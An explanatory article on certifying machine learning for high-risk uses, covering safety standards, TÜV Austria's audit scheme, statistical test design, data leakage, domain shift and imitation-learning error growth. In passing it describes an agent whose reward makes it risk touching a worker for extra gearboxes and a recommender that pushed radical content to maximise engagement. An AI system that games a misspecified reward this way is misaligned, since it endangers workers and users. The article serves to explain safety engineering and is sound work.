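# Can machine learning be certified for high-risk uses such as robots working alongside people?

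## What does it mean to certify that a machine is safe?

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or person meets stated requirements. For machines, the requirements mostly concern injuries such as crushing, cuts, burns and electric shock. Machine learning, in which a program takes its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, came late to this system. In March 2021, the inspection company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz proposed a way to certify it. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) limited the procedure to low-risk uses and judged fully autonomous robots in workspaces shared with humans to be "still some time away from certification".

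Suppose a robot arm and a worker assemble gearboxes at the same bench, and the manufacturer asks a certifier to approve the arrangement as safe. What the certifier would be approving depends on which of the arm's functions use machine learning. If a neural network (a model made of adjustable numerical weights, which training sets) only chooses the next part, and a conventional safety controller stops the arm whenever the worker comes too close, the certifier can largely ignore the network. But the network may itself detect the worker. Or training may have shaped everything the arm does, with no separate stopping function, which leaves the certifier little to examine besides the network.

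### Who signs, and what the signature covers

For most machines sold in the European Union, the maker assesses the product and declares that it meets the law, without an independent body signing off. EU law singles out some riskier products, which since December 2009 have included the control logic that carries out safety functions. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, explains that the maker may still assess these products alone where officially listed ("harmonised") standards cover them. Otherwise the maker must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, which examines a sample of the product or approves the maker's quality management. A maker can also voluntarily hire an inspection company to reassure customers.

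The criteria for certification also vary. Laws set broad aims, and standards turn them into engineering detail. A maker who follows a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption that the product conforms. A private catalogue such as TÜV Austria's brings no such presumption, and its weight comes from the company's reputation.

Other industries divide the work of certification differently. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) compares cars, aviation and rail. Car equipment needs no certificate of its own, but each new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms. Aviation authorities set objectives for the whole aircraft and recognise certain industry standards as acceptable ways of meeting them. In rail, an independent assessor must report on each system before the applicant can seek approval. One way to gain acceptance is to show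 that a new system is no riskier than a similar one already running, but robots that use machine learning have few such predecessors.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international electrical standards, defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk (IEC, 2004), so none of these signatures means that nobody will get hurt. In an example from IEC (2022), a hazard would kill about one person every ten years. A protective function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to about one death every 800 years, and the machine can carry a valid certificate even though it could still eventually kill someone.

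A certificate covers only the design that the certifier examined, in the use and surroundings that the maker described. Installing a certified laser scanner does not make the whole robot cell certified, because the scanner may be mounted in the wrong place or the arm may need longer to stop than the scanner's range allows. Winter and colleagues point out that trust in the auditors' competence and experienced judgement is also crucial to most certification.

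### From a hazard to a safety function

The part of machine safety most important for the bench is functional safety, which depends on a control system acting correctly when a hazard arises. In the IEC's example, a sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before its windings overheat is functional safety, but thicker insulation is not, because it protects against the heat passively.

The engineer starts by identifying the hazards. Here, the arm could strike the worker or trap a hand against the bench. The engineer then tries to design these hazards away, for example with a lighter arm or a layout that leaves no gap where a hand could be trapped. If some risk remains, the engineer defines a safety function, which is an action of the control system that keeps the risk acceptable.

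IEC's worked example is a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the blade. Hazard analysis shows that if the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the control system must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A separate risk assessment shows how reliably the system must do this. In the example, it must meet safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), on a scale that runs from 1 to 4 in the general standard IEC 61508. The level applies to the switch, circuit, motor and brake together, not to any single component.

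Machine builders more often use a related standard, ISO 13849, which has a scale of performance levels (PL) from a to e. According to IFA, the required level depends on whether the likely injury is reversible or is permanent or fatal, whether the person is exposed often or for long, and whether they can still get out of the way. Exposure usually counts as frequent if the person has to intervene more than once every 15 minutes.

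For the arm at the bench, the injury could plausibly be permanent and exposure near-constant. If the arm moves slowly, the person may also have a fair chance of escape, which gives PL d. If escape is scarcely possible, the required level is PL e. The 2023 edition of the standard made it harder to claim a fair chance of escape. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), escape now counts as scarcely possible if any one of three factors is unfavourable: how fast the danger arises, whether there is space to avoid it, and whether the person can perceive it. A fast arm approaching from behind would fail on speed and perception.

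The engineer then writes a specification for the function, covering the event that triggers it, the reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which it must be active, what happens when the power fails, and the conditions for a restart. The specification also defines the safe state, a condition the machine can enter at any time to remove the hazard. For an arm bolted to the floor, this usually means standing still.

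### How rarely must it fail?

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to act. IFA gives the ranges for the performance levels and notes that each SIL spans a factor of ten. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* puts SIL 4, which machinery does not use, at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ranges for the lower SILs follow from that.

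| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per failure at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours (about 38 years) |
| SIL 2, PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (about 114 years) |
| SIL 3, PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |

SIL 1 also takes in PL b, which is why its range is wider than that of PL c.

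Engineers calculate this figure from the robot's parts, because checking it by observation could take a thousand years. Component makers supply a mean time to dangerous failure for each part. Engineers invert it to get a failure rate, then add the rates of all the parts that must work. Suppose the stopping function needs a scanner (10⁻⁷ per hour), a safety controller (2 × 10⁻⁸) and six joint drives (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ each). Each part alone is good enough for PL d, but their combined rate is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just above the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶.

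In most designs, the engineer may claim no more than 100 years between dangerous failures for a channel (one complete path from sensor to motor), however good its parts are. That is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or PL c. To reach a higher PL, the designer has to add automatic self-tests or a second channel that still works when the first has failed. Engineers broadly trust these methods, which are old and all assume that the thing that fails is a part.

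### Why software gets no failure rate

A program doesn't wear out as a relay does, so when it fails, the cause is an earlier mistake in specification, design or (for learned systems) training. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions return. Duplicating the hardware doesn't protect against it, because two identical channels running the same faulty program fail together.

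Such mistakes are common. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and traced each to the stage where it originated. According to the IEC, 44% came from the specification, 15% from design and implementation, 6% from installation, 20% from changes made after the machine entered service, and 15% from operation and maintenance. The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeated the analysis unchanged from 1995, though its publisher held that the lessons still applied. Still, in the largest group, engineers could have built exactly what was specified and the accident would still have happened.

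The standard does not put a number on how likely software is to fail systematically in the next hour. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reproduces the IEC's explanation from 2005, which was that experts did not widely accept that conventional reliability statistics apply to systematic behaviour, so in general a maker can demonstrate the hourly figures only for random hardware failures. "SIL 2 software" therefore means software developed with techniques judged appropriate for a SIL 2 function.

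Those techniques form a sequence of steps, which engineers draw as a V. The team starts down the left side by writing a specification of the safety function, then a software specification, a system design, the design of each module, and finally the code. It then works up the right side, testing the modules, their integration, and the finished software against the software specification. At each step someone checks the result against the step before, and IFA recommends a reviewer who took no part in writing the specification. For PL d and e, the team also analyses how data and control flow through the code, partly to find places where a signal from an ordinary controller could override one from the safety controller.

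The V depends on traceability. An auditor can pick the requirement "stop when a person comes within 80 cm", find the module that implements it, read the lines that compare the measured distance with 80, and ask for the test that exercised them. The auditor can also start from any line of code and ask which requirement it serves.

Programs developed through this process still contain errors. IFA cites an estimate of two or three errors per thousand lines even in well-written software, compared with about 25 in ordinary code. The certificate relies on an engineering judgement, well supported by experience, that a stricter process yields a safer function.

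### When the function comes from data

Suppose the arm instead detects the worker with a camera and a neural network. An auditor can trace the program around the network, which is ordinary software, but the network itself is a long list of numbers. Anyone with access can follow every multiplication, which is why Winter and colleagues object to calling it a black box. Following the arithmetic does not help with the auditor's question, though, because no line compares a distance with 80 cm and no single weight corresponds to "person". The requirement enters the network only through the examples that somebody chose for training.

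Familiar kinds of error have new causes in machine learning. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error in any learned model: the family of functions that the developers chose may not contain the right one, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training algorithm may stop at a poor solution. All three produce systematic failures. If a model misclassifies an image of a crouching worker in a grey coat, it will misclassify that image every time, even though no component is broken.

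Standards give little guidance on certifying machine learning. Delseny and colleagues found that the development standards for aircraft, cars and railways do not provide for activities such as collecting and labelling data or training a model. DGUV reports that the software section of the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

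Small problems are an exception. If a network has few inputs and each can take only a limited number of values, a developer can try every combination. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which compares the model's output with a formally defined correct answer for every allowed input and uses a "safety net" to correct the remaining errors. This makes full verification against requirements possible again. The method does not work for camera images, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, and nobody has a formal definition of which of them show a person.

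For such functions the evidence has to come from testing on samples, and what a test can establish depends on how the model learned. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer, such as an image with the label "person" or "no person". The algorithm searches for a function that reproduces the labels and, ideally, also gives correct answers for new images. Developers check this on a separate test set. In reinforcement learning, the model is not given correct answers. The model, usually called an agent, tries actions in a real or simulated environment and receives a reward, perhaps for each gearbox it finishes. It learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. An action may lead to a reward only many steps later, and each action changes the situation the agent faces next.

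A supervised detector has a measured error rate, which conventional software lacks. If it misses 12 people in 10,000 test images, its estimated error rate in future use is 0.12%. This estimate assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that one unchanging process generates the training data, the test data and all the data the model receives in use, and that each example is drawn independently of the others. In symbols, the probability of seeing the examples z₁ to zₙ together is P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ), with the same P throughout.

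At a workbench, both parts of the assumption can easily fail. New work clothes or low winter sun through the window change P. Video frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them may contain only a handful of independent observations. The data from a robot trained by reinforcement learning are inherently dependent, because each movement affects what its sensors pick up next. At best, testers can treat each whole working run as an independent draw, but a run takes far longer to collect than an image.

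## How is a low-risk machine learning application certified?

TÜV Austria began with supervised learning, where an auditor can measure how often a model is right. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025), the white paper on the scheme's second edition, gives a low-risk example. A camera photographs each painted metal part a machine produces, and a model decides whether the paint is scratched. If the model is wrong, a customer receives a scratched part or the factory throws away a good one, but nobody gets hurt.

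### Four levels of harm

The audit is stricter when a failure could do more damage. Winter and colleagues defined four criticality levels (CL) to determine how strict it should be.

| Level | What a failure could cause | What the developer must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| CL 1 | No harm to living beings, no loss of confidential data, no ethical or privacy concerns | The basic minimum of competent development |
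| CL 2 | Limited, non-permanent injury; temporary loss of non-critical data or services; ethical violations that harm no identifiable person | Industry standards and state-of-the-art practice |
| CL 3 | Death or lifelong impairment; environmental damage; manipulated data with severe financial consequences; attackers in control of the system | Great care in development and documentation, with safety and security measures beyond usual best practice |
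| CL 4 | Death or lifelong impairment of many; permanent environmental damage; loss of information or services that the organisation cannot survive without | As for CL 3, plus formal validation of every component |

The worst possible consequence of any kind sets the level. Unlike a performance level, the scale does not account for exposure or the chance of escape. The scratch detector belongs at CL 1. A network that detects the worker at the gearbox bench would be at CL 3, because missing the worker could cause a permanent injury.

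The 2021 edition covered only supervised learning at CL 1 and CL 2. Each requirement in its catalogue has a level, and a developer must meet every requirement at or below the application's level. At CL 2, for example, the developer must also test the model under safe, realistic conditions with entirely new data. The catalogue included a few requirements for levels the edition did not yet cover. From CL 3, an independent party would have to supervise that test.

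### From gap analysis to certificate

The 2021 catalogue has about 200 requirements in three chapters. One covers secure software development, from staff training to patching. Another covers the data and the model, and the third covers ethics and data protection.

The developer receives a document explaining the requirements and compares the application with it to find what is missing, a step called the gap analysis. At a kick-off meeting, the developer and the auditors agree on what the certificate will cover. The auditors then read the documentation and interview the people responsible for each process. In the technical inspection that follows, they go through records such as test reports, meeting logs and measurement results. Their final report lists what they checked and how, and separates substantial shortcomings from lesser ones.

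The scratch detector's developer would have to give an auditor plausible reasons why a conventional program could not do the job well enough. Some requirements are critical, meaning that the developer must meet them completely. For example, the developer must not have used the test photographs in developing the model.

Winter and colleagues argue that auditors should inspect the data and the algorithms that produced the model. The auditors do not try to interpret its weights. An auditor asks where the photographs came from, who labelled them and how the developer divided them between training and testing, instead of tracing a requirement to a line of code. These checks give weaker assurance than tracing, because a careful process can still produce a model that fails on certain kinds of input. Certification therefore depends heavily on the measured test result.

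The certificate is valid for three years, and the auditors return every year and after any major change. During that time, the developer may not make even a small update to the model without a follow-up audit, which is usually shorter than the original one.

### Defining what the test result applies to

An accuracy figure means little unless the developer states which inputs it describes. The 2025 edition calls this statement the stochastic application domain definition, and it has three parts:

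- **Use and operating conditions.** The system looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts from one type of machine, which several Austrian sites use.
- **Technical requirements for the inputs.** These include the permitted sizes and colours of the parts, and the resolution of the photographs.
- **A sampling procedure.** This explains how to draw independent test examples, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

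The sampling procedure can change the result dramatically. Suppose that 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and that the model is right about 85% of the blue parts but only 5% of the red ones. (That is far worse than guessing, but it keeps the arithmetic clear.) If the tester picks parts at random from production, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 5% = 69%. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, it is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%. Schweighofer and colleagues compare this model with two others:

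| Accuracy on blue parts | Accuracy on red parts | Overall, if 80% of the sample is blue | Overall, if the colours are balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 69% | 45% |
| 20% | 85% | 33% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Both ways of sampling are legitimate. A random sample can be used to estimate how many parts the model will judge correctly in a normal week, while a balanced sample gives a rare colour as much weight as a common one. A buyer who knows only the overall figure cannot tell which kind of sample was used. For a person detector at the gearbox bench, the equivalent of the red parts might be workers who are crouching or half hidden. They would make up little of a random sample, but the arm could injure them as badly as any other worker.

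The definition is a written text, so two people may disagree about whether an unusual part falls within it. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. They similarly take the true domain to be what reasonably informed users would collectively understand the text to mean. People can still disagree about borderline cases. The EU AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, calls for representative data, but Schweighofer and colleagues point out that nobody has yet defined exactly what this means for complex inputs such as images.

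### Setting and testing the pass mark

The developer then sets minimum performance requirements, which are thresholds the model must exceed, based on the product's purpose, any legal duties and the risk analysis. The developer should do this before development or early in it.

Choosing what to measure is as important as choosing the threshold. Winter and colleagues imagine a test for an illness that affects 100 out of 10,000 patients. A model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but useless, because it misses every ill patient. A better requirement would set a minimum for the share of ill patients that the model finds.

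The model must exceed the required accuracy by more than luck could easily explain. Suppose the requirement is 90% and the model judges 94 out of 100 test photographs correctly. A model whose true accuracy was only 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. Testers usually accept no more than a 5% risk of passing an inadequate model, so this one does not pass. If it judges 188 out of 200 correctly, which is also 94%, the probability falls to 3.2% and the model passes.

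Small test sets can also cause good models to fail. With 100 photographs, a model needs 96 correct answers to pass, and one with a true accuracy of 94% would fail about seven times in ten. Testing for rarer errors requires much larger samples.

Schweighofer and colleagues warn that it is "an illusion" to think that performance tests alone can show whether a system is good enough. They also expect the developer to list abnormal situations, such as a type of part the model was not designed for, and to collect test data for each one. The developer must show that the system recognises these inputs and switches to a fallback, which for the scratch detector could be a human inspector.

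### What goes wrong in practice

The 2025 edition lists mistakes that auditors found in earlier certification projects. Some developers used machine learning for a task that a few simple rules could have handled. Others had too few test examples to draw a firm conclusion, or chose a measure that did not account for the most serious errors.

Many of the mistakes involve data leakage, in which the model is developed using information it should not have, or will not have in use, so its test results look better than they should. For example, auditors found frames from the same video in both the training and test data. They also found developers who had adjusted the whole dataset before splitting it, which let properties of the test examples influence training.

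Leakage can be hard to spot. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a published study in which a team trained a model to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The team first split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The model could then do well by memorising features of individual patients. When the team later put all of each patient's images in the same set, performance dropped. A person detector could fail in the same way if the same few workers appeared in the training and test images.

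Vague or badly chosen domains were another common problem. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended it for use across Europe. Others tested their model on images filtered to imitate difficult operating conditions instead of photographs taken in those conditions.

The list does not show how common each mistake was or how many applicants failed. An earlier paper on the same method, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), reports that implementing and documenting these principles in a certifiable way "challenges even advanced developers to the limits of their capabilities".

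### When the factory or the model changes

The model stays the same after certification, but its surroundings may not. The factory might buy paint from a new supplier, or a lamp above the camera might grow dim. In normal operation nobody labels the photographs, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest watching the inputs instead, and support this with a mathematical bound:

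|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q)

Here err_p(f) is the average error of model f in the domain p where the developer tested it, and err_q(f) is its average error in the new domain q. The distance d(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the same set of inputs. If one photograph in ten now shows a new kind of part, and nothing else has changed, d(p, q) is 0.1. The model's error can then rise by at most 10 percentage points.

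The bound holds only if the correct answer for a given photograph stays the same. If the factory tightens its definition of a scratch, accuracy can fall without any change in the inputs. Measuring d is difficult for images, because standard statistical comparisons become much less sensitive when each input consists of thousands of numbers. Developers can first compress the images with another neural network and then compare the compressed versions. If they find a shift, they still need some newly labelled photographs to learn whether it lowers accuracy.

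If it does, the developer will probably want to retrain the model. Retraining can make a network worse at things it previously did well, so the old test result doesn't apply to the new version. The developer could test each update, but every test adds another 5% risk of passing a model that falls short. If a developer produces a series of inadequate updates and tests each one independently, the probability that at least one passes is 5% after the first test, 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% after the second and 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% after the third, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

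One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but the developer would need to know in advance how many updates there will be. Schweighofer and colleagues propose fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer tests updates in the order they appear, each at the full 5%, and stops permanently at the first failure. The first inadequate model in the sequence has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, no later model is tested. The risk of ever approving an inadequate model therefore stays at or below 5%, however many updates follow.

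The drawback is that a good model can fail by bad luck, which also ends the sequence. A variant called the fallback procedure lets testing continue after a failure by dividing the 5% among the planned updates beforehand. A developer might assign 2.5% to the first update, 1.5% to the second and 1% to the third. If the first passes, its share carries over and the second only has to pass at 4%. If the first fails, its share is lost and the second has to pass at 1.5%. Schweighofer and colleagues present all this as a possible approach that still needs research.

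### What the certificate is worth

Schweighofer and colleagues state that TÜV Austria's scheme is "not part of an accredited conformity assessment scheme", so no accreditation body vouches for it. It is also not the assessment by a notified body that the EU AI Act requires for certain high-risk systems. They describe a certificate as "a conformity statement based on a set of requirements", and expect the approach to satisfy future European standards. They found that the accredited schemes available in 2025 concentrated on management practices or on single aspects of performance, whereas TÜV Austria's auditors examine both the trained model's results and the way the company works.

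Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the audit is, because TÜV Austria keeps the full catalogue, including further proof requirements and notes, for its auditors. For this reason, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) used a fully public catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for the trial certification in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*. They tried to certify an art installation in which a film changes course according to the emotion a small neural network detects in the viewer's face.

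The installation did not pass. Autischer and colleagues rated its risks as low or medium and closely examined its reliability and fairness. They judged its reliability certifiable with better testing and documentation. They judged its fairness not certifiable without major work, because they found no fairness measures and no definition of the groups that the system should treat equally. The original developers had moved on, so they were not there to fill some of the gaps, as a normal applicant could have. The Fraunhofer catalogue also relies entirely on documentation and does not require the auditor to examine code. The trial shows that even a small and fairly harmless system can fail for lack of evidence, but one trial on an abandoned art project cannot show how commercial audits turn out.

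It is not entirely clear whether the scheme still stops at CL 2. When the scheme began, JKU Linz announced that it covered applications of low to medium risk, and TÜV Austria's chief executive said that more safety-critical uses and other kinds of machine learning would follow. The 2025 edition does not mention criticality levels, so it neither repeats nor lifts the old limit. TÜV Austria's product page, *Solution*, still includes the restriction to supervised learning. That wording may be out of date, since the page advertises the 2025 white paper but lists the 12 functional categories of the 2021 catalogue, not the 13 of the new one.

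In September 2025, TÜV Austria (2025) promoted the new edition as a step towards the safe use of AI in medicine, industry and mobility. In November, TÜV Austria (2025) offered performance tests and preparation for certification, under its own scheme and international standards, to developers of critical systems that need an independent assessment under the AI Act. These announcements suggest that the company is willing to work on applications above CL 2, but neither mentions one that it has certified.

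## Why does that procedure stop short of robots working among people?

TÜV Austria's 2021 catalogue covered only supervised learning, and only the low-risk levels CL 1 and CL 2. Winter and colleagues chose supervised learning because its tasks have a clear mathematical definition, from which an auditor can derive rules for judging a model. They chose low-risk uses mainly because industry urgently needed those certificates, and left the higher levels until they had more research and field experience. Robots that work among people often fall outside both limits, so these two separate problems are easy to confuse.

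### Severe harm and missing answers are separate problems

How much damage a failure could do has nothing to do with whether the task has known correct answers. All four combinations exist:

| | Someone can give the correct answer | Nobody can give the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A failure injures nobody** | A network that looks for scratches in paint | A program that plays the board game Go |
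| **A failure could injure or kill** | A network that detects the worker at the gearbox bench | An arm that learned all its movements by reinforcement learning |

The white paper by Delseny and colleagues considers only supervised learning, where the model trains on examples with known answers, and only when training ends before the system enters service. But it covers every level of criticality, including the most critical functions in aircraft, trains and cars. Even for this kind of learning, the group identified seven main challenges, among them specifying what the model should do and showing that its data are representative.

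An auditor could in principle use the same kind of test for the network that detects the worker as for the scratch detector, with a much stricter pass mark. But the auditor has no set of correct answers for judging the arm that learned all its movements.

### An action has no label

Winter and colleagues explain the lack of known correct answers using AlphaGo, a Go program that learned largely by reinforcement learning, with winning as the reward. The correct move in any position is the best possible one. A computer could work this out in theory, because Go has fixed rules and no element of chance, but they ask the reader to assume that it cannot, as is common in real-world tasks. Under that assumption, nobody can say whether a particular move was correct.

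An auditor might ask for a weaker guarantee that the program never makes "silly" moves. Winter and colleagues reject this too. A move that looks silly may win the game because no other player would have dared to make it. They conclude that a guarantee that does not match the goal perfectly always reduces performance.

"Always" is too strong. Let Π be all the ways the program could behave, C the ones that respect some limit, and J(π) the performance of behaviour π. Then

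max J(π) over C ≤ max J(π) over Π

The two sides are equal when the best behaviour already respects the limit. Training also rarely finds the best behaviour, so a rule against blunders may improve the program it produces.

The larger problem is that the argument concerns a certificate for playing the best Go. A machine safety certificate covers whether the arm stays within certain limits, not whether it assembles a gearbox in the best way, and whether the arm stopped before it reached the worker has a definite answer. Machine builders routinely accept the lost output that such limits cause. Suppose the arm finishes 30 gearboxes an hour and the worker's approach stops it ten times an hour, for 12 seconds each time. The stops take two minutes, enough time to make one gearbox, but no factory would be allowed to remove the stopping function to recover that output.

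A controller can check speed and distance at every instant, but a series of movements within the limits can still hurt someone. For example, the arm might set a heavy housing down near the edge of the bench, and ten seconds later the housing might slide off onto the worker's foot. An engineer could add a rule about edges, but only after thinking of this case, and would have to think of every other such case too.

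An agent whose reward penalizes injuries can still learn to risk causing them. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each gearbox and loses 100 for touching the worker. If reaching across the worker would gain one extra gearbox, the agent scores better on average by reaching whenever the chance of contact is below 1%. A safety function forbids the movement regardless of how many gearboxes it would gain. The reward may also leave out something that people care about. Winter and colleagues give the example of a social media system that learned to recommend radical political content because its objective was to keep users engaged.

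The Go argument shows that TÜV Austria's accuracy test does not fit the arm's individual actions, but it may still be possible to certify limits on those actions.

### A robot's mistakes change what it sees next

Developers can create labels for actions by having a person demonstrate the task. They record the sensor readings and the demonstrator's action at each moment, then train a model to predict the action from the readings. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, looks just like supervised learning.

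The resemblance ends once the robot starts to act. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the model's own actions influence its later inputs, so those inputs no longer come from the same process as the training data. A skilled demonstrator keeps the gripper centred over the gearbox and so never shows how to recover from being 3 cm off. If the model drifts that far, it has no examples of what to do, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

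Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage, which grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost when the model acts, and J(π*) is the expected total cost when the expert acts. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, T is the number of steps, and ε is the model's error rate in the situations the expert encountered.

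Some tasks really do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a model predicts a sequence and uses each output as the input for the next. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

This is what happens if a mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time on the expert's data (ε = 0.001), the formula gives:

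| Steps | Mistakes if they did not compound (Tε) | Mistakes in the sequence task | Upper limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

An arm that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. A statistical test on recorded demonstrations measures ε, so it would correctly give an accuracy of 99.9% for every row of the table, even though the model in the last row is wrong 28% of the time.

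Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the developers add these examples to the training data. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. It is small when the expert can quickly put things right, but it may be large next to a person, because no later action can undo a crushed finger. Collecting the examples also means running a model that still makes mistakes, so developers would have to do it in simulation or with nobody in reach.

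Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that behaviour cloning can limit the model's shortfall against the expert to linear growth with the length of the run, without any corrections from the expert. The developers must train with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model applies one policy at every step, and that the candidate models include one that matches the expert. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run once the researchers had adjusted the rewards for length.

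People do not always act the same way, though. A worker may pick up a bolt from the left in the morning and from the right in the afternoon. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary like this, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

The problem is worse when actions vary continuously, as joint angles and motor forces do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially, even if the expert and the learned policy are both simple and the system seems benign. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, an error of 1 mm would become 13 cm after 100 steps. When the physical system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out such growth. However, even plain behaviour cloning prevents it if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the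 usual path.

These results all show what can happen, but they do not predict how often a particular arm will fail. They mean that a tester cannot work out the error over a whole task by measuring the error on single steps and multiplying by the number of steps. The tester has to let the robot carry out whole tasks.

Reinforcement learning largely avoids this particular mismatch because the agent learns from situations it brought about itself. However, most of those situations are simulated. Schweighofer and colleagues note that real-world training is often risky, slow and expensive, so developers usually train in a simulator and then adjust the model with real data. The real bench will still differ from the simulated one.

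### People and workplaces change

In their 2021 catalogue, Winter and colleagues assumed that the data would not change between the test and later use, but acknowledged that this might not hold for high-risk applications such as automated driving. A factory can keep the lighting, camera and part position constant for a scratch detector, but it has much less control over its workers. They bring visitors and carry boxes that hide their arms. Once they learn that the robot always stops for them, they may also start to reach in closer, and the robot's detector will have to handle poses that were rare in its test.

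Even a deliberate attempt to recreate the old conditions can fail. Schweighofer and colleagues cite researchers who followed the original procedure to collect new test images for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Leading models still did worse on the new images.

Under the bound in the 2025 edition, a model's error can change by at most d(p, q), the distance between the old and new domains. This limit is the same however small the original error was, so it is reassuring for a scratch detector but much less so for a person detector. Suppose 1% of the images now come from conditions that were absent from the test, so d is 0.01. A scratch detector that was wrong 6% of the time will now be wrong at most 7% of the time, but a person detector that missed 0.1% of workers might now miss 1.1%, or eleven times as many. To guarantee that misses no more than double, the operator would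 have to show that d is at most 0.001.

Schweighofer and colleagues give the bound in a form that no general formula can improve on, because for any shift there is some possible task on which the error changes by the full distance.

Comparing the images directly does not give a useful value for d either. Two photographs from a real camera almost never match in every pixel, so two sets of them have no images in common, and a direct comparison would put the distance at 1, the maximum, even if both sets came from the same bench on the same morning. Compressing the images first gives a more useful figure, but compression can only remove differences between the domains, so the measured distance may be smaller than the real one. A large measured distance is a good reason to raise an alarm, but a small one does not show that the detector is still safe, because the compression may have discarded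 what changed, such as the colour of the workers' new gloves.

A model's confidence does not reliably warn of its mistakes. Winter and colleagues point out that the usual last step of a classifier, which turns its scores into probabilities, can produce high confidence for inputs far from anything in the training data. A detector might assign a probability near zero that a worker in a welding mask is a person.

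Schweighofer and colleagues list domain shift among the topics beyond their current scheme. They leave open whether a domain has really shifted or its original definition was incomplete. If a worker comes to the bench on crutches, that could be a new condition or one the developers should have tested from the start. Liability may depend on the answer, but the arm has to stop in either case.

### Does an open model solve the problem?

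Winter and colleagues call neural networks "white boxes" because anyone with access can follow a network's arithmetic, and they argue that this openness makes certification possible. With a black box, an auditor could not assume that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, so the auditor would have to try every input.

After an accident, an investigator with access to a network's weights can replay exactly what it computed. TÜV Austria's auditors make little use of that access, since they do not try to interpret the weights. Their performance test needs only inputs and outputs, so a model with hidden weights and well-documented training could pass it just as well. The auditors do need access to the development process.

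Access to the model also does not establish that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Attackers can often make a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person would not notice. Schweighofer and colleagues report that defences still struggle when the attacker has direct access to the model, so openness can also help attackers.

Explanation methods can highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The 2021 catalogue requires some ability to interpret the model at CL 3 and CL 4, but four years later Schweighofer and colleagues knew of no method that could confirm that a model uses the correct features. Current methods can only help to reveal incorrect ones, such as a watermark. If the highlighted area is a worker's bright safety vest, the developer has reason to test the detector on people without vests. The developer learns much less if the highlighted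 area is the worker's body, yet the auditors had met developers who became overconfident because the highlighting fell on the middle of the object.

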